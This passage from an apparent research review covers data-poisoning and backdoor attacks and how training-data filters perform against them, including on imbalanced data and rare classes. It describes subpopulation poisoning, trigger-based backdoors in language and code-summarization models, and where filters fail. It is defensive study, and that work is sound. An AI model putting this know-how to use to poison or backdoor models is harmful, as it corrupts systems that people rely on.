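The hat attack works only on pictures with an added hat. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) study an attack that needs no trigger. The attacker picks a naturally occurring group and plants training examples that resemble its members but have a different label. The trained model then misclassifies the group, while its other answers barely change. With 126 planted examples, the researchers lowered a model's accuracy on one cluster of CIFAR-10 images by 74 percentage points.

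Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learners cannot resist such an attack. The proof assumes two classes and data that falls into *k* separate groups. The learner knows which group each example belongs to and gives each group the majority label among its training examples. They call a learner "locally dependent" if it decides about each group from that group's labels alone.

The attacker copies the examples in the smallest group and flips their labels. This ties the vote, and one more poisoned example reverses it. The smallest of *k* groups can't contain more than 1/*k* of the data, which caps the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs. A rare group requires far fewer. If a group makes up 1% of the population, 20 poisoned examples are enough for a dataset of 1,000 examples, with a probability above 99%.

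No filter can repair this using only the data, because the data now contains the same inputs with both labels in equal numbers. If the attacker plants more poisons than the group has members, the genuine examples become the anomalies. Jagielski and colleagues showed this with a simple classifier and three groups of 20 points, adding 30 poisons to attack one group. They then applied TRIM, a filter that repeatedly drops the highest-loss points and retrains. TRIM dropped the genuine points as if they were poisons, which made the damage worse.

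The proof's conditions fit nearest-neighbor classifiers and some linear models, but the claim that neural networks also decide locally is a conjecture. In the experiments, no group's accuracy fell to zero even with twice as many poisons as group members, which suggests that neural networks decide only partly locally. Larger networks were more vulnerable. On a set of face photographs, with as many poisons as group members, accuracy on the five worst-hit groups fell by an average of 13 points in a small model and 39 in a large one. *Fragile Giants* (2024) also presents evidence that larger models decide more locally.

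Existing filters gave little protection against these attacks. Jagielski and colleagues gave the TRIM filter the exact number of poisons, but on the face photographs it increased the damage about as often as it reduced it. It eliminated a 48-point loss in one group but increased the loss in another from 24 points to 26.

They also tried two backdoor filters on a language model that classified film reviews. Spectral signatures deleted 15% of the training data but caught only 13.3% of the poison, slightly less than random deletion would catch. Activation clustering deleted 31.1% of the data and caught 44.7% of the poison, but this reduced the loss in the targeted group only from 51 points to 48.

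### Information that breaks the tie

Jagielski and colleagues note that their theorem covers only defenses without human input. A defender with a few trusted examples from the attacked group could tell which set of labels was genuine. But defenses of this kind typically use between 10 and 1,000 trusted examples with the same mix as the training data, and Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suspect that such sets contain too few minority examples. In their backdoored version of Waterbirds, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the data, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one of them, and about 30% of the time it would contain none.

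Group labels can help a defender avoid deleting a whole minority, but only if they don't depend on the class labels that the attacker controls. The poisons in that dataset were landbirds on land with the label "waterbird", so grouping examples by label and background puts them with the genuine waterbirds on land. The poisons make up 1.0% of the data, and the genuine examples are only slightly more numerous. A rule that protected this group from deletion would therefore protect nearly as much poison as clean data. To separate the two, someone would have to look at the birds and check the class labels too.

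Provenance, a record of where each example came from, adds information that the example itself may not contain. If a group's genuine members came from a museum archive and the flipped copies from anonymous uploads, the defender would know which to distrust. Provenance would help less with rare data that also comes mostly from anonymous uploads.

In theory, knowing the form of the attack helps most. A defender who knows the distributions of both clean and poisoned data can run an ordinary statistical test between the two. Trusted clean examples also become more useful once the defender can rule out some attacks. Pichler and colleagues prove that if a defender can learn to detect the remaining attacks from clean data, enough clean examples work almost as well as knowing the attack.

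Defenders can sometimes work out the form of the attack themselves. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who teach a model a trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned examples. Because the training procedure can learn the rule from these labels, a defender with as many examples as the attacker used, each marked as a trigger or not, can run the same procedure and recover the rule equally well. Kaneko tested three published attacks on four language models. The attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with average accuracies of 79% to 90%, and the defender's reconstructions reached 80% to 88%.

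The proof doesn't cover attacks that optimize the poisoned inputs themselves. The defender also has to obtain examples of the trigger first, perhaps by investigating an incident. Even if the defender reconstructed the trigger perfectly, filtering could still remove rare data. If the trigger were a hat, for example, deleting every match would also delete genuine photographs of cats in hats.

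## How much clean data filters remove in experiments

The theory does not establish how much clean data the filters remove in practice. Han and colleagues offer one of the most direct comparisons, because they ran several filters on the same poisoned datasets and counted how many images each filter deleted and how many of those were poisoned.

### Four filters on the same poisoned images

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, with 500 clean-label poisons among the 50,000 training images. They tested the feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching attacks at strengths of ε = 8, 16 and 22, where ε is the most the attacker may change any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255. The results are averages over 20 runs of each combination of attack and strength.

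Han and colleagues tested four filters: Deep k-NN, EPIC, Meta-Sift and their own, SAGE. Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean, and they deleted the 1,000 lowest-ranked. SAGE was the only filter given images that an expert had already checked. It compares every image with these 22, which include two known poisons.

These are the results at ε = 8, with the rates calculated from the published counts:

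| Attack | Filter | Images removed | Poisons among them | Recall | False positive rate | Removal precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Feature collision | SAGE | 995 | 490 | 97.9% | 1.0% | 49.2% |
| | Deep k-NN | 221 | 34 | 6.8% | 0.4% | 15.4% |
| | Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 37 | 7.4% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| | EPIC | 9,192 | 388 | 77.6% | 17.8% | 4.2% |
| Bullseye Polytope | SAGE | 847 | 500 | 100% | 0.7% | 59.0% |
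| | Deep k-NN | 252 | 65 | 12.9% | 0.4% | 25.6% |
| | Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 70 | 13.9% | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| | EPIC | 9,243 | 448 | 89.6% | 17.8% | 4.8% |
| Gradient matching | SAGE | 844 | 482 | 96.4% | 0.7% | 57.1% |
| | Deep k-NN | 205 | 19 | 3.8% | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| | Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 24 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| | EPIC | 19,405 | 58 | 11.6% | 39.1% | 0.3% |

Only SAGE caught most of the poisoned images without deleting many clean ones. In each of the nine combinations of attack and strength, it caught at least 96% of the poisoned images and deleted between 0.6% and 1.0% of the clean ones.

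EPIC caught most of the poison in the first two attacks, but also deleted about 8,800 clean images. Against gradient matching, it deleted 19,405 images and caught 58 poisons, while deleting the same number at random would catch about 194 (39%). Filtering therefore raised the poisoned share of the data from 1% to 1.4%. At the two higher strengths, EPIC deleted about 20,000 images and still caught fewer than 60 poisons.

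Deep k-NN deleted few images, whether poisoned or clean. It deleted between 186 and 188 clean images in each of the nine combinations. It may have deleted mostly the same images each time, such as hard or mislabeled ones whose neighbors have a different label.

Han and colleagues don't report removals by class, but SAGE's removals may be concentrated in one class. SAGE looks for images that resemble known poisons, and all the poisons in each of these attacks have the same label. If all 362 clean images that SAGE deleted in the gradient-matching test came from the class with that label, the class lost 8% of its 4,500 clean images.

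### Accuracy losses that deletion can't explain

Han and colleagues also measured accuracy on ordinary test images after filtering and training. For feature collision and Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, they used transfer learning, which starts from a network that has already been trained. For gradient matching, they trained the network from scratch. They also trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 images in 200 classes, to which they added 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons. The accuracies at ε = 8, in percent, were:

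| Attack | Training | No filter | SAGE | Deep k-NN | Meta-Sift | EPIC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Feature collision, CIFAR-10 | transfer | 94.60 | 92.58 | 93.89 | 92.33 | 94.65 |
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | transfer | 94.57 | 93.66 | 94.71 | 91.55 | 94.66 |
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | from scratch | 94.87 | 89.80 | 89.73 | 89.07 | 87.87 |
| Bullseye Polytope, Tiny ImageNet | from scratch | 61.53 | 61.69 | 55.84 | 58.69 | 55.69 |

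In the gradient-matching row, accuracy with every filter was at least five points below the undefended model's, but the number of images deleted doesn't seem to explain the loss. Deep k-NN deleted only 205 of the 50,000 images and lost 5.1 points. SAGE deleted four times as many and lost the same amount, while EPIC deleted almost a hundred times as many and lost 7.0 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation for Deep k-NN's loss, because its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points across the 20 runs.

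The accuracy losses on Tiny ImageNet are even harder to explain by the number of images deleted. Deep k-NN deleted 220 of 100,000 images, and accuracy fell by 5.7 points. SAGE deleted 187 with no loss of accuracy. EPIC deleted about 40,000, and accuracy fell by 5.8 points. It caught a smaller share of the poison than deleting the same number of images at random would have.

A more likely cause is that the models were not all trained in the same way. Han and colleagues describe how they trained the gradient-matching models after filtering, but don't say that they trained the undefended models the same way. They state a single fixed training recipe only for a separate set of backdoor experiments, where the losses were mostly small. SAGE, activation clustering, SPECTRE and a filter called Confusion Training all stayed within 0.7 points of the undefended model against three of the four attacks,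 but lost between 2.4 and 5.0 points against the fourth, Narcissus.

A small difference in the training recipe can change accuracy by about half the gap that Han and colleagues found with Deep k-NN. In *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), changing only the schedule for lowering the learning rate raised the accuracy of undefended CIFAR-10 models from 91.50% to 94.18%.

Gradient matching at ε = 8 succeeded in 75% of undefended runs but in only 10% after Deep k-NN filtering, although about 481 of the 500 poisons were still in the data. Deep k-NN may have removed the few poisons that mattered most, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' work on effective poisons. Training the model differently could also have caused the drop.

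Comparing the filters with one another is somewhat safer. In the gradient-matching tests, EPIC deleted 19,000 to 20,000 more images than Deep k-NN, and its accuracy was 1.8 to 2.1 points lower. That gap may be roughly the effect of the extra deletions, assuming both used the same training recipe. The Tiny ImageNet results cast doubt on that, because there almost 40,000 extra deletions lowered accuracy by only 0.15 points.

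Some filters remove enough data to ruin a model. In the backdoor experiments with a fixed recipe, a filter called FLARE reduced accuracy from about 95% to between 46% and 55%, which Han and colleagues attribute to the amount of data it discarded. An earlier paper, *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), tested a filter that looks for unusual frequency patterns in images. The filter stopped most attacks on CIFAR-10 but deleted so much data that accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

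### Deleting the same number at random

To measure how much a filter lowers accuracy, researchers need to compare the filtered model with an undefended one trained in otherwise exactly the same way. They also need a second comparison to separate the effect of having less data from the effect of losing examples that may be more useful than average.

Random deletion separates the effect of how many images a filter deletes from the effect of which ones it deletes. If a filter deletes 5,000 images, the researcher instead deletes 5,000 others at random, trains with the same recipe, and repeats this for several random draws. If accuracy is the same, any loss from filtering comes from the number of images deleted. Lower accuracy after filtering than after random deletion suggests that the filter deletes unusually valuable examples, while higher accuracy suggests that it deletes redundant or harmful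 ones. A stricter version randomly deletes as many images from each class as the filter did, which shows whether the choice of images within a class matters, apart from any change in class balance.

The same control gives a baseline for security, because random deletion also removes some poison, and training on less data might weaken an attack. If EPIC deletes 39% of a dataset and the attack stops working, deleting a random 39% would show how much of the effect came from the size of the deletion alone. Han and colleagues cite an earlier test in which several of five methods for picking out clean data did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

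Han and colleagues did not run a random-deletion control. The closest substitute is their transfer-learning experiment, in which EPIC deleted about 9,200 images, or 18% of the data, with no loss of accuracy. CIFAR-10 is evidently redundant enough that a pretrained network doesn't need those images. A network trained from scratch might lose more accuracy, because it has to learn everything from the remaining data.

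### Running the defense on unpoisoned data

A second control is to run the defense on data that contains no poison. Every example it deletes is then a false positive, and any loss of accuracy is harm that the defense causes even when nobody has attacked.

Xu and colleagues ran this control on a large scale, but seven of the eight defenses in their main comparison repair a finished model, for example by retraining it on trusted data or removing suspicious neurons. These seven don't delete training examples, so the harm they do doesn't directly measure lost data. The experiment still shows why the control matters.

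For each poisoned model, Xu and colleagues trained a twin on clean or nearly clean data with the same recipe, schedule and random seed, then applied the same defense to both. Most twins had up to ten poisoned images in their training data because the benchmark software doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero. They kept a twin only if the attack succeeded on it less than 5% of the time. Using twins with no poisoned images changed the measured harm from the defenses by at most 0.35 points.

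All seven repair methods lowered the twins' accuracy, by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points on average. One of them, SAU, lowered accuracy by 1.39 points on poisoned models but by 2.70 points on the twins. Testing SAU only on poisoned models would therefore understate the accuracy lost when a defender's data is clean.

Xu and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If a model has a backdoor with probability *p*, the expected cost of a defense is

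(1 − *p*) × (cost on a clean model) + *p* × (cost on a backdoored model)

With a 5% chance of a backdoor, the expected drop from using SAU is 0.95 × 2.70 + 0.05 × 1.39, or about 2.6 points. The same formula applies to filters. Most developers who filter a dataset as a precaution probably have little or no poison in it, so most of the expected drop comes from the first term, which covers the case without poison.

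The eighth defense, anti-backdoor learning, does select training examples. It lowered accuracy by 33.2 points on the twins in the main comparison, and it ruined 41 of 50 twins across several attacks. In Li and colleagues' own tests on unpoisoned data, the loss was at most 1.6 points. The review *SoK* found no loss on unpoisoned CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 training images in 100 classes, where accuracy averaged 79.9% with and without the method. These differences suggest that the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the implementation and its settings.

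### Filters on unpoisoned data

HARVEY, which discards the examples that a deliberately backdoored model finds easy, did fairly well in this test. Zhao and Wressnegger ran it on three unpoisoned datasets, including GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes:

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | With HARVEY | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.87% | 93.79% | 0.08 |
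| CIFAR-10 | WRN16-1 | 89.42% | 88.52% | 0.90 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 98.10% | 97.38% | 0.72 |
| GTSRB | WRN16-1 | 97.42% | 96.12% | 1.30 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 58.35% | 57.78% | 0.57 |

The smaller network, WRN16-1, lost more accuracy than ResNet-18 on both datasets where Zhao and Wressnegger tested the two. They give no removal counts for these runs, but the counts for poisoned data can be calculated from the precision and recall they report. HARVEY removed all 5,000 poisoned images and about 4,000 clean ones when tested against BadNets on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a false positive rate of 8.8%. Accuracy fell by 0.46 points.

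A defense can also set aside much more data without losing much accuracy if it still learns from that data in some way. Zhao and Wressnegger tested an older method called DBD, which treats half of the dataset as suspect. Against the same attack, about 20,700 of the 25,000 suspect images were clean, or 46% of all clean images. Accuracy fell by only 0.56 points, probably because DBD discards the suspect images' labels but continues to learn from the images themselves.

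Activation clustering gave less predictable results. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) trained five models on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. The filter flagged the smaller cluster in a class if it contained at most 35% of the class. It flagged nothing for three of the models, but 1,731 and 1,499 images for the other two. On a set of 4,708 chest X-rays, it flagged nothing for any of the five.

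Tamang doesn't explain the difference between seeds, but the limit may be the reason. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, so 1,731 images would be 34.6% of one class, just under the limit, and 1,499 would be 30.0%. If each count came from a single class, the filter removed about a third of that class even though its overall false positive rate was only about 3%. A slightly different split would have put the cluster over the limit, and the filter would have kept every image in it.

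*SoK* found a much larger drop in accuracy with spectral signatures. On unpoisoned CIFAR-100, average accuracy with the filter was 69.1%, almost 11 points lower than with no defense. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it was 0.1%, the level of random guessing. But in Tran and colleagues' original tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy after filtering was comparable to the 92.67% of a model trained on clean data.

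The number of images per class may explain part of the difference. A defender who expects 250 poisons would delete 375 images from every class. That is 7.5% of a CIFAR-10 class but 75% of a CIFAR-100 class, which has only 500 training images. *SoK* used the default settings for every defense and reports accuracy but not how many images were removed, so its results can't confirm this explanation.

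Its results for Meta-Sift are also hard to interpret. On unpoisoned CIFAR-100, accuracy averaged only 12.6%, but on ImageNet the filter caused no apparent loss. Meta-Sift was designed to select a small, reliably clean subset, by default 1,000 examples. A model trained from scratch on only that subset of CIFAR-100 would have about ten images per class. Han and colleagues instead used Meta-Sift's ranking to delete 1,000 images and keep 49,000. Two experiments with Meta-Sift can therefore remove very different amounts of data.

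### Filtering code

There is less evidence from outside image classification. *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested spectral signatures on models that write short summaries of Python functions. The attacker added harmless-looking code or renamed variables as a trigger, and the backdoored model described any function containing the trigger as safely loading data from disk. Le and colleagues poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data and had the filter remove 10% or 15%.

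These budgets guarantee a large loss of clean data when poison is rare. If 1% of the data is poisoned and the budget is 10%, even a filter that ranked every poisoned example as more suspicious than every clean one would delete 9.1% of the clean examples. With a 15% budget, it would delete 14.1%.

The average quality of the summaries changed little. Le and colleagues measured it with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a summary matches one written by a person. An unpoisoned model scored 17.5 on ordinary code. In the nine attack settings for which they report scores after filtering, BLEU on ordinary code changed by between −1.03 and +0.73 points. As in the transfer learning experiments with EPIC, the models had already learned a lot, in this case from pretraining on other code. The BLEU scores are also averages, so summaries of unusual kinds of code could have become worse without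 changing the scores much.

Le and colleagues looked for features that might explain the filter's mistakes, such as the length and complexity of the functions. The poisons that the filter missed were longer on average than those it caught when it used representations from CodeBERT, but shorter when it used representations from CodeT5. They compared wrongly deleted clean functions only with poisoned ones, not with the clean functions that the filter kept, so we can't tell whether it favored ordinary code over unusual code.

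Their results also show that recall alone is a poor guide to security. Across all settings, its rank correlation with the success of the defense was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation for the share of kept examples that were clean was 0.76. The difference is partly because recall doesn't reflect how much poison there was to begin with. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, a filter that catches 90% of 10,000 poisons leaves 1,000 in the data, while one that catches half of 1,000 leaves 500.

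The filter's settings also mattered. In one case with 5% poison, the attack succeeded every time against the usual settings but only 4.3% of the time against the best settings Le and colleagues found. They chose the best settings by measuring attack success, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

### What researchers usually report

*SoK* reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses, including filters, published between 2018 and 2025. About 65% of the papers at AI conferences reported attack success, but only about 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%. Most papers did not discuss what the defense does when there is no attack. More papers have discussed this over the years, but often vaguely. *SoK* recommends that every paper report clean accuracy with the defense running on unpoisoned data.

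Even papers that report detection rates may define them differently. Le and colleagues, like Han and colleagues, call the false discovery rate a false positive rate. A reader can calculate the actual false positive rate only if the paper also gives the number of examples removed and the size of the dataset.

Researchers used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to test more than 73% of the defenses in the review. Neither dataset has rare classes, so these tests can't measure how a filter affects them.

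## What happens when classes differ greatly in size

Lin and colleagues tested how filters perform on rare classes. They started with balanced image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, and deleted training images until the largest class was 2, 10, 100 or 200 times the size of the smallest. They left the test sets unchanged.

They did this in two ways. In a long-tailed dataset, class sizes shrink exponentially. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, give a common formula for this. With *k* classes numbered from 0 and N₀ images in the largest, class *j* keeps

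Nⱼ = N₀ · ρ^(−j/(k − 1))

For ten classes with N₀ = 5,000 and ρ = 100, the sizes are 5,000, 2,997, 1,797 and so on, down to 83 and 50.

In a step-imbalanced dataset, the small classes all have the same size. Lin and colleagues usually made nine of the ten classes small. A CIFAR-10 training set with ρ = 100 then has one class of 5,000 images and nine classes of 50, or 5,450 images in total. The nine small classes make up 8.3% of the data at ρ = 100 and 4.3% at ρ = 200.

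The simulated attacker takes random images from the small classes, adds a trigger and relabels them as the largest class. A model trained on imbalanced data already tends to predict the largest class, which makes the attack easier. On MNIST, the attack success rate rose with ρ even when the number of poisoned images stayed the same. With extreme step imbalance, poisoning 0.3% of the images (about 18) gave a success rate above 95%.

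### Deleting nothing or deleting almost everything

Lin and colleagues tested twelve existing defenses with the settings that their developers recommend, and did no extra tuning for imbalance. These are the results for three of them against BadNets on step-imbalanced MNIST. Each cell gives recall and then the false positive rate, in percent:

| Filter | ρ = 2 | ρ = 10 | ρ = 100 | ρ = 200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
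| Activation clustering | 61.8 / 10.4 | 57.2 / 8.9 | 31.5 / 0.8 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| ASSET | 88.1 / 38.0 | 97.5 / 53.1 | 33.3 / 52.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| SCALE-UP | 98.9 / 17.5 | 100.0 / 56.8 | 100.0 / 84.3 | 0.1 / 0.2 |

Activation clustering gradually stops flagging anything. Judged by its false positive rate alone, it would seem to improve as the imbalance grows.

SCALE-UP fails in the opposite way, at least up to ρ = 100. It multiplies an image's pixel values and flags the image if the model's prediction stays the same. At ρ = 100 it flags all the poison but also 84.3% of the clean images. The small classes make up only about 8% of the data, so it must be flagging more than 80% of the largest class. ASSET, which looks for poisoned images within small batches of data, does worse than chance at ρ = 100, flagging 52.7% of the clean images but only 33.3% of the poison.

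The same attack on CIFAR-10 gave these results. The last row is RPP (randomized probability perturbation), the filter that Lin and colleagues propose:

| Filter | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 100 | ρ = 200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1 / 5.6 | 55.6 / 1.2 | 29.7 / 5.3 | 0.1 / 0.0 |
| Activation clustering | 97.8 / 2.8 | 56.1 / 16.1 | 39.2 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Confusion Training | 93.9 / 8.7 | 75.1 / 12.6 | 0.0 / 14.0 | 0.0 / 3.2 |
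| SCALE-UP | 100.0 / 19.3 | 95.8 / 44.0 | 90.7 / 45.3 | 67.3 / 54.1 |
| RPP | 98.5 / 5.9 | 96.7 / 3.2 | 100.0 / 9.2 | 83.3 / 14.3 |

At ρ = 100, Confusion Training has the worst combination of errors, deleting 14% of the clean images and catching none of the poison. Even mild imbalance weakens some filters. At ρ = 2, spectral signatures and activation clustering both miss more than 40% of the poison.

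The near-zero rates for spectral signatures at ρ = 200 are hard to explain, because a filter with a fixed budget always deletes something. Deleting just 24 clean images out of 5,225 would give a false positive rate of 0.5%.

### Why the statistics become unreliable

Lin and colleagues attribute these failures to statistics that filters compute for each class or for the whole dataset. The largest class dominates the dataset-wide statistics, while the small classes have too few examples for reliable statistics of their own.

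A rough calculation shows how this affects two of the filters. If the attacker poisons 0.3% of the data, as in several of Lin and colleagues' other experiments, a class of 5,000 in balanced CIFAR-10 receives 150 poisons, which make up 2.9% of the resulting total. At ρ = 100 the dataset is much smaller, so the class of 5,000 receives only 16 poisons, which make up 0.3%.

If the poison lies 6σ from the other examples, where σ² is the ordinary variance in each direction, it adds 1.02σ² to the variance along its own direction in the balanced case but only 0.11σ² in the imbalanced case. The spectral filter is therefore unlikely to use that direction when the classes are imbalanced. Activation clustering has a similar problem. Giving the 16 poisons their own cluster would lower the average squared distance to the cluster center by 0.11σ², but splitting the clean images in half would lower it by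 about 0.64σ². The algorithm therefore splits the clean images, and neither half is small enough to flag.

This calculation also suggests that imbalance may not be the only cause. The number of poisons falls with the size of the dataset, and a filter might miss 16 poisons in a balanced dataset too. Hayase and colleagues found that the spectral filter could fail on balanced CIFAR-10 with as many as 256 poisons. Running the filters on balanced data with the same small number of poisons would show how much of the failure comes from imbalance.

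The spectral filter's budget threatens the small classes more directly. A defender who expects 16 poisons would delete 24 images from every class, which is 0.5% of the largest class and 48% of each small one. In the small classes, the choice of images would also be partly random, because 50 examples are too few to estimate the main direction of variation in a representation with hundreds of dimensions.

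Other filters look for predictions that are unusually stable or easy to learn. According to Lin and colleagues, a model biased toward the largest class also gives stable predictions for clean images, so SCALE-UP mistakes those images for poison. Confusion Training uses randomly labeled data to disrupt everything the model learns except the trigger, then looks for examples that the model still fits. When the attacker's target is the largest class, the model also fits clean images from that class easily.

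Lin and colleagues blame two filters' mistakes partly on small classes. STRIP perturbs each image and flags it if the model's prediction stays confident, and they suggest that clean images from small classes can behave this way. TED tracks how an image's representation changes from layer to layer. They argue that imbalance distorts these patterns and makes rare images harder to tell from poison. As imbalance increased from ρ = 1 to ρ = 100 on CIFAR-10, STRIP's false positive rate against BadNets rose from 10.3% to 22.4%, and TED's from 2.9% to 9.3%. The explanations are plausible, but Lin and colleagues don't report which classes the extra false positives came from.

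An attacker can also choose a small class as the target. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) points out that the poisoned examples then dominate that class. A filter could therefore mistake its clean images for the poison, as TRIM did with clean data in Jagielski and colleagues' simple example.

Deep k-NN was not among the twelve defenses, but Peri and colleagues tested it on imbalanced data. They started with 50 images per class, including five poisoned ship images designed to make the model misclassify one frog, and then reduced the number of frogs. The filter became less reliable once the frog class was less than 70% as large as the others. When they copied images from the small class, which is the fix they recommend, the filter stopped nearly every attack.

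Copying also raised test accuracy by up to 8% when there were few frogs. Some of this gain may have come from training on a balanced dataset rather than from better filtering. But copying could backfire if the poisons were labeled "frog", because the defender would copy them too.

### Scoring each example by its stability

RPP avoids class statistics by testing each image separately. Lin and colleagues expect a trigger to hold the model's prediction steady when they add random noise to the image, while predictions for clean images should change more. They first train a model on the suspect data. If **p**(x) is the list of probabilities that this model gives to the classes for image *x*, the score is

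ΔP(x) = E‖**p**(x) − **p**(x + ε)‖∞

Here ε is random noise from a normal distribution, ‖·‖∞ is the largest change in any one class's probability, and E is the average over the noise. In practice, three noisy copies are enough. If the largest changes for a clean image are 0.50, 0.35 and 0.44, its score is their average, 0.43. A poisoned image might have changes of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, for a score of 0.02. RPP flags images with scores at or below a cutoff, which it sets using trusted clean images.

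RPP still flags a fair amount of clean data as poisoned. In BadNets tests at all five imbalance ratios, its false positive rate ranged from 5.9% to 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.2% to 23.9% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Lin and colleagues compared RPP with the twelve defenses using ten attacks on CIFAR-10. At ρ = 100, RPP caught 52.2% to 100% of the poisoned images and flagged 3.4% to 24.9% of the clean ones.

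The score depends on a model that learned from imbalanced data, even though it doesn't depend on class statistics. It also ignores the image's label. If the model confidently mistakes a rare-class image for the largest class, and noise doesn't change the prediction, RPP will treat the image as poison. A rare-class image with an uncertain prediction would be less likely to be deleted. RPP could therefore spare some rare images and delete others, and the overall rates don't show how many fall into each group. Lin and colleagues warn that unrepresentative trusted images could lead to uneven false positive rates, especially for underrepresented groups.

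They also call RPP certified, citing a theorem that it is guaranteed to catch poison with a large enough trigger. But the proof shows only the converse, that poison with a low enough score must have a large trigger. Poison with a large trigger could still have a high score, and RPP would miss it, so the measured recall is better evidence of what RPP catches. That recall can fall when the attacker knows the method. With a weaker trigger and 10% of the data poisoned, RPP caught 46.5% of the poison at ρ = 200 and flagged 23.0% of the clean images.

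### What a dataset-wide rate hides

All of these false positive rates cover the whole dataset, so losing a rare class barely changes them. Deleting all 50 members of one class from 10,000 clean examples adds only 0.5 percentage points to the rate.

Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at ρ = 100 leave similar room for hidden losses. Ignoring the few poisons, the dataset has 5,000 images in the largest class and 450 in the other nine. The published rates are compatible with a wide range of losses from those nine classes:

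| Filter | False positive rate | Clean images flagged | Possible loss from the nine small classes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Activation clustering | 0.4% | about 22 | 0–5% |
| Spectral signatures | 5.3% | about 289 | 0–64% |
| RPP | 9.2% | about 501 | 0–100% |
| Confusion Training | 14.0% | about 763 | 0–100% |

Even the 22 images that activation clustering flagged could make up 44% of a single small class. If they all came from the largest class instead, removing them would do little harm.

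Lin and colleagues also tested RPP on ten classes from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in which some species are naturally rare. Across six attacks, RPP caught 74.8% to 87.1% of the poisoned images and flagged 10.9% to 24.3% of the clean ones. These rates don't show whether rare species lost a larger share of their clean images than common ones.

The only separate figure for small classes is a "minority AUC" in a CIFAR-10 experiment, which was 0.823 at ρ = 100, compared with 0.858 overall. Lin and colleagues don't define the term, and it may measure the accuracy of the model behind RPP rather than that of the filter.

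False positives can be concentrated in one part of a dataset, and a filter's overall removal rate doesn't show this. Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard, their filter for image-text pairs, on an unpoisoned collection of captioned web images. It removed 5.00% of all pairs, but 43.46% of those that ranked in the top tenth on at least three of its six measures of oddity. These groups are not classes, and the pattern did not hold everywhere they looked.

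### Class-by-class evidence from labeling errors

The clearest class-by-class evidence comes from research on ordinary labeling errors. Many methods for handling these errors keep the examples with the lowest loss and treat the rest as mislabeled, which is the same rule a loss-based poison filter uses.

Ma and colleagues tested a filter called Co-teaching, in which two networks train together and each picks low-loss examples for the other to train on. They used DermaMNIST, which has 7,008 training images of skin lesions in seven classes, and changed about 20% of the labels. Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labeled images in the largest class. In two of the small classes, it discarded every correctly labeled image early in training, and the model's accuracy on those classes was zero. Most of the mislabeled images had lower losses than the correctly labeled ones in those two classes.

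In this case, the damage was partly visible in overall accuracy, which fell from 80.0% with ordinary training to 73.1%. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues made a long-tailed version of PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, with ρ = 100. Co-teaching raised overall accuracy from 82.5% to 87.6%, even though it did worse than ordinary training on the small classes. On the original PathMNIST, whose classes are of similar size, co-teaching did better than ordinary training on every class, which is good evidence that the imbalance caused the harm.

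Comparing losses only within a class avoids part of the problem. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, *Learning from Long-Tailed Noisy Data with Sample Selection and Balanced Loss* (2022) found that images wrongly labeled as the largest class tended to have lower losses than correctly labeled images from the smallest class. But among images with the same label, the mislabeled ones tended to have higher losses.

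*Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data by Preventing Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) therefore selects the same number of low-loss examples from each class, set as a chosen share of the average class size. With a share of one half, the quota for Lin and colleagues' dataset at ρ = 100 would be 272 images per class. Every small class would keep all 50 of its images, along with any poison that had its label, while the largest class would keep about 5%.

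Accuracy on rare classes can also fall when a defense removes no data. *Mithridates* (2023) cut the cat class in CIFAR-10 to 500 images and searched for training settings that resist backdoors. The more resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats. The paper's explanation is that strong backdoors target unusual inputs, so a model that learns less about unusual inputs is harder to attack.

This cost may be avoidable. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a small branch to the network to absorb the trigger during training. It reports accuracy for each class of GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, and finds only minor losses in some classes. Its explanation is that the branch has too little capacity to learn the rare signs, so the main network learns them instead.

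## What filters do to minority subgroups

A filter can remove a minority subgroup from a class and still leave the class large, so even class-by-class removal rates can miss the loss. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested for this by running EPIC, which deletes examples with isolated gradients, on two datasets in which they knew each image's group.

### Which images EPIC deleted

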